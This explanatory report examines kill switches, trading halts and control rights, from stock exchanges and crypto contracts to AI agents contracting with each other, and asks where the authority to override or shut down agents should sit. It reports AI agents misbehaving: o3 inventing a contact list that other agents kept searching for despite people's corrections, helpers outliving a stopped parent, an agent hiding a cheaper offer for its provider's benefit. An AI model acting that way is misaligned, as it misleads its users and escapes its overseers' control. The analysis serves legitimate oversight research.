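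The rule can assign control of the switch to the right party without ensuring that the switch is built properly. Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year when its router failed, and its compliance staff had concluded that the company met the requirements. In their review, they mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading, and it had responded with fixes for that particular mistake.

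### Switches at the exchange

Many exchanges offer their members a kill switch as a backup. The Federal Register's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change To Adopt a Kill Switch for NOM* (2015) describes the one on Nasdaq's options market. When a member sends a message, the exchange cancels the member's open orders and refuses new ones. The member can apply this to its whole business or to particular accounts, but not to a single security.

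The message joins the same queue as everything else, so any trade that reached the exchange first still goes through. Stopping is also easier than restarting, because the member can press the switch alone but has to ask exchange staff out loud to let it back in. The clearing firm, which guarantees the member's trades, can ask to be notified when that happens.

European rules make similar powers compulsory. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU regulation on trading firms that the UK has kept, requires a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue at once and to identify which algorithm, trader or client sent each one. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), as reproduced in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires venues to be able to suspend a member on their own initiative or at the request of the member, its clearing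 firm or the regulator.

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own unexecuted orders, everywhere | Trades already made |
| Broker | A customer's orders, before they reach the exchange | The customer's orders through other brokers |
| Exchange | A member's access and unexecuted orders | The same member on other exchanges |
| Clearing firm or regulator | In Europe, a member's access, by asking the exchange | One bad order among many good ones |
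| All exchanges together | The whole market, when prices fall by a set amount | The faulty program alone |

European guidance also deals with rented software, which is what the pump manufacturer uses. In a briefing from February 2026, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, wrote that a firm using someone else's trading algorithm remains fully responsible for it. The contract should give the firm an "unconditional capacity" to suspend or end the trading without the provider's consent or help. The briefing isn't binding, but it is based on regulations that are. If it covered manufacturers buying seals as well as investment firms trading shares, the pump manufacturer could switch off the procurement company's agent itself.

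ESMA also warns that when AI systems adjust themselves, many small recalibrations can add up to a large change in behaviour that nobody has tested. Knight's counter caused a similar problem, since the company moved it seven years before anyone found out that the move mattered.

### Stopping everyone at once

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 9% and then rebounded. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago exchange CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

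The market recovered without anyone stopping the fund manager's program, which kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders. It has an interest in that explanation, though the timing fits. The pause didn't cover individual shares, some of which sold for a penny in the following minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

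The market-wide trading halt did not take effect that day because its lowest trigger was a 10% fall. Regulators have had to reset these triggers repeatedly, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The first triggers, introduced in 1988 after the October 1987 crash, were set in points on the Dow Jones index. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall, and when trading was first halted in 1997, the market was down only 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, and prices fell again until they hit the second trigger. Since 2012, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 has stopped trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

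### Do halts work?

The 7% trigger stopped the market four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. The halts worked mechanically, with trading stopping on time in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options series. Around 5,000 options trades went through anyway, and the exchanges cancelled them.

It is harder to say whether the March 2020 trading halts calmed investors. The New York Stock Exchange argued that they had, citing the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with industry advisers. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, likewise found that share prices stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. The SEC called the exchanges' evidence "not conclusive", though it saw no sign that the halts had done harm. The effect of the halts is hard to isolate because we can't observe the same market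 in March 2020 without them, and the days that triggered them were unusual before trading began.

A badly designed halt can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Both triggers went off on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the regulator dropped the scheme after four trading days. Many observers blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt traps them. WFE looked for this effect in the American halts of 2020 and found the opposite, with traders avoiding aggressive trading just before a halt.

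Even a good halt does some harm, since it stops people who have done nothing wrong from trading. Someone who needs to sell shares to meet a payment at noon can't do so while the market is shut.

### Trading agents that consult a language model

The older trading programs followed fixed rules, but language models now make some trading decisions. Published designs for these newer systems seem to have dropped many of the safeguards that exchanges and brokers learned to add. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 designs from academic papers. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven had released their code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model.

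Wang and Saxena gave three language models shares and a fake news headline, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market where 400 agents behaved like these models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Even without an attacker, agents that tended to sell as prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

US exchanges pause trading in a single stock when its price gets stuck at the edge of a permitted band, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. This pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the model removed both effects.

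None of the seven code releases could place a real order, so their missing limits are less alarming than they sound. Wang and Saxena worry that builders will copy these designs into products that can. In the United States, a broker's own checks would still apply to such a product. Those checks might not help much against a fake headline, because each agent sells shares it owns, once, in a normal amount, so a broker looking for an error like Knight's would see 400 ordinary sales.

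### The DAO, where nobody had a switch

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically. The DAO was an investment fund built from smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. People used ether, Ethereum's currency, to buy tokens that would let them vote on what the fund financed. The fund had no manager, and under its terms, the code took priority over any plain-language description of it. By the end of May 2016, it had raised about $150 million.

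Because of a flaw in the code, the contract sent ether to a withdrawing investor before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker used a second contract to request another withdrawal during each payment, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. Nobody could suspend the fund. A group of volunteers rescued most of the remaining ether by exploiting the same flaw before other thieves did.

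The fund's rules prevented the attacker from spending the stolen ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to propose changing the blockchain. They dropped their first plan, which was to freeze the ether, after researchers found that attackers could exploit the change to clog the network. The second plan moved the ether into a new contract that let investors take their money back. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% of the vote was in favour, though it represented only around 5% of all ether. On 20 July most of the people running the network installed the change. A minority refused and kept the original chain going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed.

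Opponents of the reversal reasonably argued that investors had agreed to be bound by the code, that the attacker had done only what the code allowed, and that a network that reverses one transaction may come under pressure to reverse others. Supporters could answer that no investor had knowingly agreed to what the attacker did. The fund's creators had in effect tried to write a complete contract, and when a gap appeared, the residual control right belonged to whoever ran the network's computers.

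They have been reluctant to use it again. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a contract that many digital wallets depended on, locking up more than 500,000 ether. A proposal to restore the money failed in an informal vote the following year. Victims of a faulty contract can therefore hope for a rescue only if the loss is large enough and the timing lucky enough to persuade thousands of strangers to support one.

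### MakerDAO, where the switch cost money

MakerDAO, which renamed itself Sky in 2024, built a shutdown mechanism into its smart contracts. Its main product was Dai, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Borrowers created Dai by locking up other cryptocurrency as collateral, and holders of a separate token, MKR, voted on the system's settings.

Under the design that MakerDAO launched in November 2019, MKR holders could trigger an emergency shutdown by depositing 50,000 MKR, about 5% of the total, in a special contract. The shutdown fixed the price of all collateral. Borrowers could then withdraw any collateral not needed to cover their debts, and Dai holders could exchange their Dai for a share of the rest. The process paid everyone out in an orderly way, whereas switching off Knight's router would only have stopped it.

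The contract permanently destroyed the deposited MKR. At $500 a token, pressing the switch would cost $25 million, which discouraged mischievous use. But a few holders would also be paying for a rescue that benefited everyone, so each had a reason to wait for someone else to do it.

On 12 March 2020, the price of ether fell by more than 40%, and the system's software began auctioning the collateral of borrowers who had fallen below the required level. The network was so congested that few bidders got through, and some won a total of more than $8 million of collateral with bids of zero. MKR holders discussed an emergency shutdown but decided against it. They later covered the system's shortfall by issuing and selling new MKR, and voted not to compensate the borrowers.

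Keeping the system running may well have been right, since Dai survived. But the right to shut it down belonged to other people, not to the borrowers who lost their collateral.

### Tornado Cash, which has no owner

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its main contracts, in a procedure that involved more than a thousand volunteers. Since then nobody has been able to alter the contracts, turn them off or block a user.

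The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, alleging that the service had laundered more than $7 billion, some of it for North Korean hackers. The code-sharing site GitHub quickly removed the project, and Circle froze its dollar-linked tokens at the listed addresses. Use of the mixer fell, but its smart contracts kept working for anyone who could reach them.

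Six users sued. The law allowed the Treasury to block property in which a foreign person or organisation had an interest, so the case depended on whether the contracts were property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the unchangeable contracts were not property. Nobody could own them, because nobody could stop others from using them. These contracts also have no owner under Grossman and Hart's definition.

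The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A month later a district court in Texas ruled that the original listing had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. The appeals ruling doesn't cover contracts that someone can still change, and courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow it. The judges acknowledged that Congress could also rewrite the law.

Prosecutors have charged the mixer's developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. These cases may deter other programmers from building something similar, but the developers can no longer stop the mixer, even under a court order.

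There is a case for software that nobody controls, because any switch that an honest operator can use can also be used by a thief, or by a government the users have reason to fear. In May 2023 an attacker took over the voting system that runs the changeable parts of Tornado Cash and took tokens from it, but couldn't touch the money in the unchangeable pools.

### What an open market for agents would lack

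Stock exchanges are easier to police than most places where AI agents will trade, because every order for a listed share goes through a licensed member whom the regulator can identify and fine. Knight couldn't have carried on trading by e-mail after an exchange disconnected it, but a buying agent that loses its account on the parts marketplace can still write to the wholesaler.

Agent markets also have no single number to watch. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 is a crude signal, but everyone can see it at once and nobody has to interpret it. In the rush for seals after the flood, the warning signs would be scattered across wholesalers' stock records and hauliers' bookings. An operator could still set triggers inside one marketplace, such as pausing sales of any part whose price doubles in an hour, but buyers would probably move to another marketplace. In 2010, traders could similarly still sell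 individual shares while futures trading was paused.

Exchanges can also cancel a bad trade by changing a few records, because one share in a company is the same as another. But reversing a delivery of 2,000 seals means sending a lorry to collect them, and some may already be inside pumps.

Most AI agents are still much easier to stop than Tornado Cash, because they need a model, a computer to run on and a way to pay, and somebody operates each of those. Control is most likely to fail at the payment. If a buying agent pays through an unchangeable contract that releases the money as soon as a lorry reaches the gate, the procurement company can switch off the agent but cannot get the money back.

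Order checks also work better when products are standard. Brokers check the price, size and repetition of share orders, which covers nearly everything that can go wrong with an order for a known share. The same checks would stop a faulty agent from ordering 2,000 seals fifty times but, like a card's spending limit, would let through a single order for untested rubber.

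## Does contracting between agents weaken human oversight or move it?

Contracting between agents seems to both move human oversight and weaken it. Much of the power to stop agents moves to other companies, and it becomes harder for anyone to work out what a group of agents did or to undo it. How serious this is depends largely on which rules the companies share.

There are few real cases of agents contracting with each other so far. Gradient Institute researchers spoke to marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for Australia's industry department. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report that companies rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, even in-house. When an agent negotiates with another company, it usually deals with a person. For example, HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for DHL and Ryder, mostly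 with human hauliers.

Reid and colleagues sort these arrangements by the minimum governance that any two agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may meet with no rules in common. A company usually chooses its setting when it decides where to deploy an agent, but it can change setting by accident. If the pump manufacturer uses an agent to answer suppliers' questions, it no longer governs the whole system once a supplier uses an agent to ask them.

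### When one company governs every agent

Suppose the manufacturer's own buying agent starts helper agents to check certificates and compare freight prices. The manufacturer sets all their permissions, holds all their logs and can stop any of them. According to Reid and colleagues, a company in this position can apply nearly every remedy itself.

An agent without permission to do something may still ask an agent that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as already approved. The certificate checker, for example, can't spend money, but it might tell the buying agent to reorder. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Helpers may also keep running after someone terminates the agent that started them. Reid and colleagues suggest time limits, caps on the number of helpers, and recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop signal passes it to all its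 helpers.

To trace responsibility, the manufacturer has to reconstruct a decision from the logs of several agents. Better records can fill in missing steps, but sometimes no single step was decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

Corrections can also fail when all the agents have the same operator. In mid-2025, several agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist, until somebody stepped in and ended the search.

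### When companies share rules

On the parts marketplace, the manufacturer can govern its own agent but can't inspect the wholesaler's. Each pump maker might see only an ordinary purchase while the region's stock of seals runs out. The marketplace's operator can see the pattern across purchases and, if its rules allow, can slow or pause trading.

Sometimes only an outsider has a reason to step in. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In local markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by about 36%, although the algorithms could not communicate with each other. The station owners may have been supervising their software well, but they had no reason to stop it because they gained from the higher margins at drivers' expense.

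Reid and colleagues illustrate the problem of authorisation with a company that lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. The company can't reverse the deal by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A final check before the agent committed would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the manager time to cancel.

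Logs usually stop at each company's boundary, so members of a marketplace need shared agent identities and a common record that nobody can secretly alter. Each company can sign the entries for its own agents so that it can't later disown them, though a signature doesn't prove that an entry is true.

### When nobody governs the whole

The buying agent might instead find a wholesaler's agent on the open web, where no marketplace vouches for either agent. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every stranger's agent as potentially hostile. A company can restrict its own agent to a few harmless actions or join voluntary schemes for checking identities and reputations, though most of these schemes are still immature.

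It may be impossible to find out who is responsible for an agent, because nobody has the authority to require every agent to carry an identity. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for agents, could link its 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. An agent with a bad record can also return under another name.

Withdrawing an agent's permission is also difficult, because a company has no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a digital credential it issued that the credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem but are awkward for agents that run for months. Reid and colleagues also worry that agents will drift into shorthand that people can't read, though they present this as a risk, not as something already widespread.

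A company can still cap its own agent's spending, but no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. An operator that tried might have no legal protection if the interruption hurt innocent users.

### Following a stop order down a chain

Suppose the procurement company's buying agent hires three agents, each of them hires three more, and each of those hires another three. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 agents downstream. The company orders the buying agent to stop, and every agent that receives the order stops and passes it on.

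If each link works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the order reaches an average of 2.7 agents on the first level, 7.3 on the second and 19.7 on the third. About 30 agents stop and 9 keep working. Most of those 9 are on the bottom level, where an agent misses the order 27% of the time even though each link fails only 10% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real chains may be much more or less reliable.

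| How the order travels | Average number still working, out of 39 | Chance that all 39 stop |
|---|---|---|
| Down the chain, with each link 90% reliable | 9.3 | 2% |
| Down the chain, with each link 99% reliable | 1.0 | 68% |
| Down the chain, with one shared fault that blocks every link 10% of the time | 3.9 | 90% |
| Directly to each agent through a common channel that is 90% reliable | 3.9 | 2% |
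| Through both the chain and the common channel | 0.4 | 68% |

A shared fault, such as a bug in software that all the agents use, lowers the average number still working, because failures no longer build up from one level to the next. But when the order does fail, all 39 agents carry on. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models that gives some reason to expect shared faults. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

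A common channel could be a list of cancelled permissions that every agent checks before it acts. An agent on the bottom level would then no longer depend on the two levels above it to pass on the order to stop. But whoever runs the list can stop all 39 agents by mistake, and the agents need a rule for what to do if the list goes offline. Expiry dates also help, because if permissions last an hour and nobody renews them, the 9 agents that missed the order stop within the hour.

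The calculation assumes that all 39 agents should stop. That may be true inside one company, but the haulage broker's freight agent also works for other customers, and the procurement company has no right to shut it down. That company can only cancel its own booking, perhaps for a fee. A shutdown order therefore usually becomes a cancellation request when it reaches another company, and an agent that keeps working may be doing what its own principal wants.

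### What a stop order cannot undo

A stop order doesn't cancel deals an agent has already made or recall information it has already shared. Once the buying agent has sent the manufacturer's pump drawings to another company's agent, the manufacturer can ask that company to delete them but can't check that it did.

Under agency law, the rules on when one person can make binding commitments for another, an agent may even be able to commit its principal to new deals after the principal has withdrawn its permission. An agent has actual authority if the principal's conduct gives the agent good reason to believe it may act, and apparent authority if that conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe so, according to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025). If the outsider knows who the principal is, either kind of authority creates a contract between the principal and the outsider (*Using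 Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2025).

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* sets out what an outsider must prove. The principal's words or actions, and not the agent's alone, must have led the outsider to believe that the agent was acting for the principal. The outsider must also show that it reasonably relied on that belief and was harmed as a result.

Suppose the wholesaler has filled fifty orders from the buying agent, and the procurement company has paid for them all. The company then withdraws the agent's authority but doesn't tell the wholesaler. Ten minutes later, a helper that missed the stop order uses the same account to buy another 2,000 seals, and the wholesaler ships them. The company could argue that the agent had exceeded its limits, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists among principals' usual defences. It would probably lose, because its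 earlier payments gave the wholesaler reason to trust the account.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, withdrawing an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. The procurement company therefore needs to notify its trading partners as well as stop the agent. A supplier that had never dealt with the company and had only the agent's word that it was authorized would have a much weaker claim.

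These rules were written for people and organisations, and courts may not apply them to software in the same way. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law as a guide to the problems and doesn't argue that it already governs AI agents. But a company is unlikely to escape a deal just because software made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form contracts that no person has reviewed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

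Software also can't share the loss. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a person who is authorized to spend up to $100 on sending a parcel but spends $150. That person may owe the principal the extra $50, which gives them a reason to be careful. A buying agent has no money and isn't deterred by the prospect of debt, so the principal has to bear the loss or recover it from the agent's deployer or developer.

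Agency law has a rule that would shorten the chain of 39. Kolt explains that an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. This rule may not limit AI agents much, since the principal could consent through a clause in the terms of service.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that outsiders check a verifiable record of an agent's authority instead of relying on appearances. If the check took a second, a wholesaler that skipped it would find it harder to argue that relying on appearances was reasonable. Withdrawals of authority would then take effect sooner, but sellers would have more checking to do.

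### The case that oversight weakens

A purchasing director could once follow an order from the first request to delivery. When agents contract with each other, the manufacturer sees only its own contract, the procurement company only its buying agent, and the broker only its lorries, and nobody can see or direct the whole process.

This matters most when the harm comes from the agents' combined actions. In GovSim, a simulation that Reid and colleagues describe, language-model agents shared a resource such as a fishery and usually used it up quickly, although they could have kept it going indefinitely. The rush for pump seals has the same structure, because a pump maker that restrains its own agent leaves more seals for its rivals. Having an agent ask a person first also puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its competitors' agents don't.

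*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so people have some leverage even where their formal rights are weak. If AI can do most of this work, that leverage fades, even if no agent malfunctions or disobeys. People may keep their votes and shares but find them harder to use, because AI increasingly shapes the information and institutions they depend on.

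Reid and colleagues briefly mention the same danger, that each handover to an agent can look sensible and well controlled while the handovers together take decisions away from people. They doubt that markets will correct this, because a loss of dignity or choice doesn't show up in a company's accounts. On this view, a pump maker might keep the right to switch off its buying agent for decades and never be able to afford to use it.

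This is a serious argument, but the direct evidence for it is limited. GovSim is a simulation, the German study concerns simple pricing software, and *Gradual Disempowerment* bases its argument on history and incentives. That argument also applies to hierarchies. A company with a hundred human directors and a million agents wouldn't need many people either, so contracts between agents are at most part of the problem. The argument would look weaker if companies that kept people in charge of important decisions competed successfully with faster rivals, or if companies often took work back from agents that performed poorly.

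### The case that it moves

Almost every deal an agent makes passes through companies that can refuse it, including the model's developer, the platform and the payment network. Some of them can now see more than they used to. With Mastercard's Agent Pay service, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can all tell when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. When the manufacturer had a purchasing department, no card company knew which buyer had placed an order.

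Insurers can't switch an agent off, but they can refuse to cover a company that runs its agents carelessly. AIUC-1, a standard from a company that also offers insurance for AI agents, requires a log of everything a chain of agents does. An insurer with many customers might also notice a fault that looks like bad luck to each of them, but only after they had lost money. Insurers are also wary of risks that could hit all their customers at once. There is little public evidence so far that insurance has changed how companies supervise agents.

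The law could encourage these companies to use their power. Kolt suggests assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right, which would often point to developers and platforms. A rule that ties liability to control alone could discourage them from exercising control. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could then avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". The Restatement partly addresses this problem by making principals liable if they are negligent in choosing or supervising an agent.

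There is good evidence that the power to stop agents has moved. Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude, and Amazon has blocked shopping agents that its customers had chosen. But these companies were at least partly protecting their own businesses. It is much less clear that they would step in to protect somebody else's customers, or know when to.

The claim that oversight has moved would be less plausible if investigators of major failures kept finding that a platform or payment company had seen the problem and let it continue. It would also be less plausible if many agents began running on their owners' computers and using payments that nobody can block.

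### The case that it improves

A manager who approves the wrong seals can often settle the matter without anyone outside the company hearing of it. When two companies trade, they have to write down what they agreed, and each keeps a copy. The wholesaler has its own reasons to question a strange order, and a customer who discovers a mistake can leave and warn others. Hierarchies can also miss their own errors for a long time, as Knight Capital did when its staff overlooked 97 emails about the fault in its router.

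Reid and colleagues offer some support for this. They say companies discover many agent failures internally and seldom report them, so public databases mostly contain the dramatic ones. But companies that trade with each other also have reputations to protect, and their contracts can include confidentiality clauses.

AI agents should at least make good records easier to keep. Kolt notes that developers can design them to log their activities automatically and in detail, which few human buyers would do. Before a deal, the two sides' agents could exchange a structured statement of the terms and alert the people in charge to any mismatch. But Jenkins and colleagues point out that the logs a supervisor needs may belong to another company. Detailed logs can also become a form of surveillance. A medical agent's records, for instance, might reveal a great deal about its patients.

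The manufacturer and the wholesaler may unknowingly run their agents on the same model, giving both agents the same blind spots, as happened with Claudius and its AI supervisor. Using different models may not prevent shared mistakes either, since the agents that searched for the imaginary contact list in AI Village came from more than one developer.

The threat to leave also has limits. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it elsewhere for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user never learns about the cheaper offer, so they have no reason to switch to another agent. The waterworks can't leave, because they were never customers of the company whose agent bought up the seals.

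Researchers could test these claims by planting the same fault in an in-house team of agents and in a chain of agents from different companies. They could measure how long it took a person to notice, how many agents stopped, and how much of the damage people reversed. If the chain did as well on all three, it would be hard to argue that contracting weakens oversight. The law on apparent authority suggests the chain would do worst on reversing the damage, because each completed deal gives another company a right to be paid.

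## Where should the authority to override and shut down agents sit?

The right to override an AI agent probably belongs with whoever knows best what the agent should be doing. The right to shut it down probably belongs with whoever runs it, plus one or two others who can see damage that the operator can't. In the pump manufacturer's case, its engineers could overrule the agent's choice of rubber, and the procurement company could shut the agent down at any time. Simpler rules would give both rights to one party, but which party depends on the rule.

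### Four rules and one flood

Under Grossman and Hart's theory, control should go to the party whose investment matters most. Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason to prefer the party with the best information, since nobody else can use control well. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, and the power to stop an agent could go to the same party. Finally, control could go to whoever pays when the agent goes wrong, because that party has the most reason to use it.

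Real contracts may follow none of these. The IBM Research position paper *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) states that residual control rights usually depend on the parties' relative bargaining power, how they share risk, and their information and expertise. Bargaining power explains why a party ends up with a right but doesn't justify giving that party the right.

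The flood at the seal factory creates two problems. The procurement company's agent is about to buy 2,000 untested seals for the manufacturer, and it is also buying up tested seals that waterworks need for repairs.

| Rule | Who should be able to stop the untested order | Who should be able to stop the stockpiling |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable investment | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Best information | Manufacturer | Marketplace |
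| Cheapest prevention | Procurement company | Marketplace |
| Bears the loss | Manufacturer, if the contract caps the procurement company's liability | Waterworks |

The investment rule gives the same result in both cases because it does not account for outsiders. In the earlier example, the manufacturer's work on its records and instructions was worth more than the procurement company's work on the agent, so the rule gives the manufacturer this authority whatever the agent is buying.

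Information is more scattered. The manufacturer's engineers know about the rubber, but only the marketplace's operator can see how many agents are buying the same part.

To apply the cheapest-prevention rule, suppose the procurement company could tell its agent to ask before changing a material, for 1 a year. The manufacturer would have to keep someone on call every weekend, which costs 8, and the marketplace would have to find out what every buyer uses its parts for, which might cost 50. The procurement company is the obvious choice for the untested seals, but the marketplace could prevent the stockpiling with a simple limit per customer.

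If whoever bears the loss could stop the agent, dozens of utilities like the waterworks could veto a company's purchases merely because they wanted the same goods. Each would be tempted to do so even when the manufacturer needed the seals more.

For the untested order, authority would go to the party with the knowledge under the information rule, and to the party that can act in time under the cheapest-prevention rule. Neither party can do the job alone. The instruction to ask before changing materials connects them, whichever company owns the agent.

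### Who pays is partly a choice

The fourth rule, which gives control to the party that bears the loss, is somewhat circular because contracts and courts decide who that is. The law can instead make whoever has control bear the loss.

Suppose adding the instruction to ask costs 1 and would prevent an expected loss of 6 a year. If the contract makes the procurement company pay only a tenth of any loss, the company saves 0.6 by adding the instruction, so it won't do it. It will add the instruction if it has to pay for the whole loss. The manufacturer could also offer to cover the cost, but only if it had thought of the problem before the flood.

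This is a good argument for matching liability to control, but liability has limits. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor avoid. Even strict product liability, which doesn't require carelessness, has exceptions for when consumers behave unforeseeably. A principal has a fair idea of what could go wrong when an agent has a narrow task, but not when it is told to "go make $1 million." The waterworks may have no claim, since buying something before somebody else does is normally lawful.

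An agent's user, the obvious person to hold liable, may also have less control than they appear to. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests shape an agent without its user knowing. The user may even believe they have exclusive control. Riedl and Desai's imaginary shopping agent, which passed over a cheaper offer because of its provider's deal with another seller, was serving a shadow principal. Making its user liable for everything it did would punish the user for the provider's choices. Stocker and Lehr want better ways to measure whose interests agents serve, but they don't estimate how common the problem is.

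### Why override and shutdown rights may belong in different hands

Overriding an agent takes more knowledge than stopping it. A card company can halt fifty identical payments without knowing anything about rubber.

Shutdown rights are also easier to share than override rights, because two instructions to stop don't conflict. If both parties can override the agent, the manufacturer may switch the order to the tested seal and the procurement company may switch it back because the tested seal is over budget. The agent could end up buying both. One party should therefore have the final say on each kind of decision. For example, the manufacturer could decide on materials and the procurement company on which wholesaler to use.

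The more parties share a shutdown right, the more likely it is that one of them will stop a healthy agent by mistake. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each month of going badly wrong and doing 500 units of damage unless somebody stops it. Each holder of the right notices the problem half the time, and has a 2% chance each month of stopping a healthy agent, which does 20 units of damage.

| Who can stop the agent | Chance of stopping a faulty agent | Chance of stopping a healthy one | Average monthly loss |
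|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 50% | 2.0% | 2.9 |
| Any one of three | 87.5% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| Any one of five | 96.9% | 9.6% | 2.1 |
| Any two of three, acting together | 50% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| Three, only if all agree | 12.5% | Almost zero | 4.4 |

With these invented numbers, three holders do better than one or five. Requiring all three to agree is worst, because any one of them can then block a stop. The ranking would change if mistaken stops did more harm, as they would for an agent that runs a hospital's drug supply.

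The figures in the table depend on the holders keeping watch independently. But each of five holders may assume that another is paying attention. If this cuts each one's chance of noticing a fault to 30%, the average loss rises to 2.7, barely better than with one careful holder.

The table also leaves out the hold-up that Hart and Moore expected from multiple vetoes. Time limits on stops would reduce it. If a day without the agent costs the manufacturer 2, someone who can stop it for a day can demand at most 2, while someone who can stop it for a month can demand up to 60. The rules would also have to forbid a second stop on the same grounds, or the holder could stop the agent again the next day. Zhang and Xu's proposal for certified delegation includes similar limits on a platform's emergency suspensions.

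### Which decisions should people keep?

Miehling and colleagues suggest dividing residual control between people and the agents themselves. Agents would keep decisions that must be made very quickly, such as swerving to avoid a collision, and decisions that need heavy computation or rely on information only the agent has. They would also keep routine decisions with clear measures of success and limited risk. People would keep long-term strategy, new tasks that require value judgements, and anything with serious or irreversible safety risks.

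Most purchasing is easy to sort this way. The agent can reorder standard motors, and a person can decide whether to change the design of a pump. But the untested seals fit both categories, because they may sell within minutes and nobody knows how the rubber behaves in drinking water. Miehling and colleagues ask how an agent could escalate a decision early enough for a person to understand it. When the categories overlap, the person should usually decide, because the manufacturer can recover from a missed sale more easily than from faulty pumps at a waterworks. This doesn't apply to a car about to hit something, because waiting for a person is dangerous.

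Small decisions can also add up. The agent might make a hundred purchases of 200 seals, each well within its limits, and empty every warehouse in the region without asking anyone. A limit on the weekly total would prevent this.

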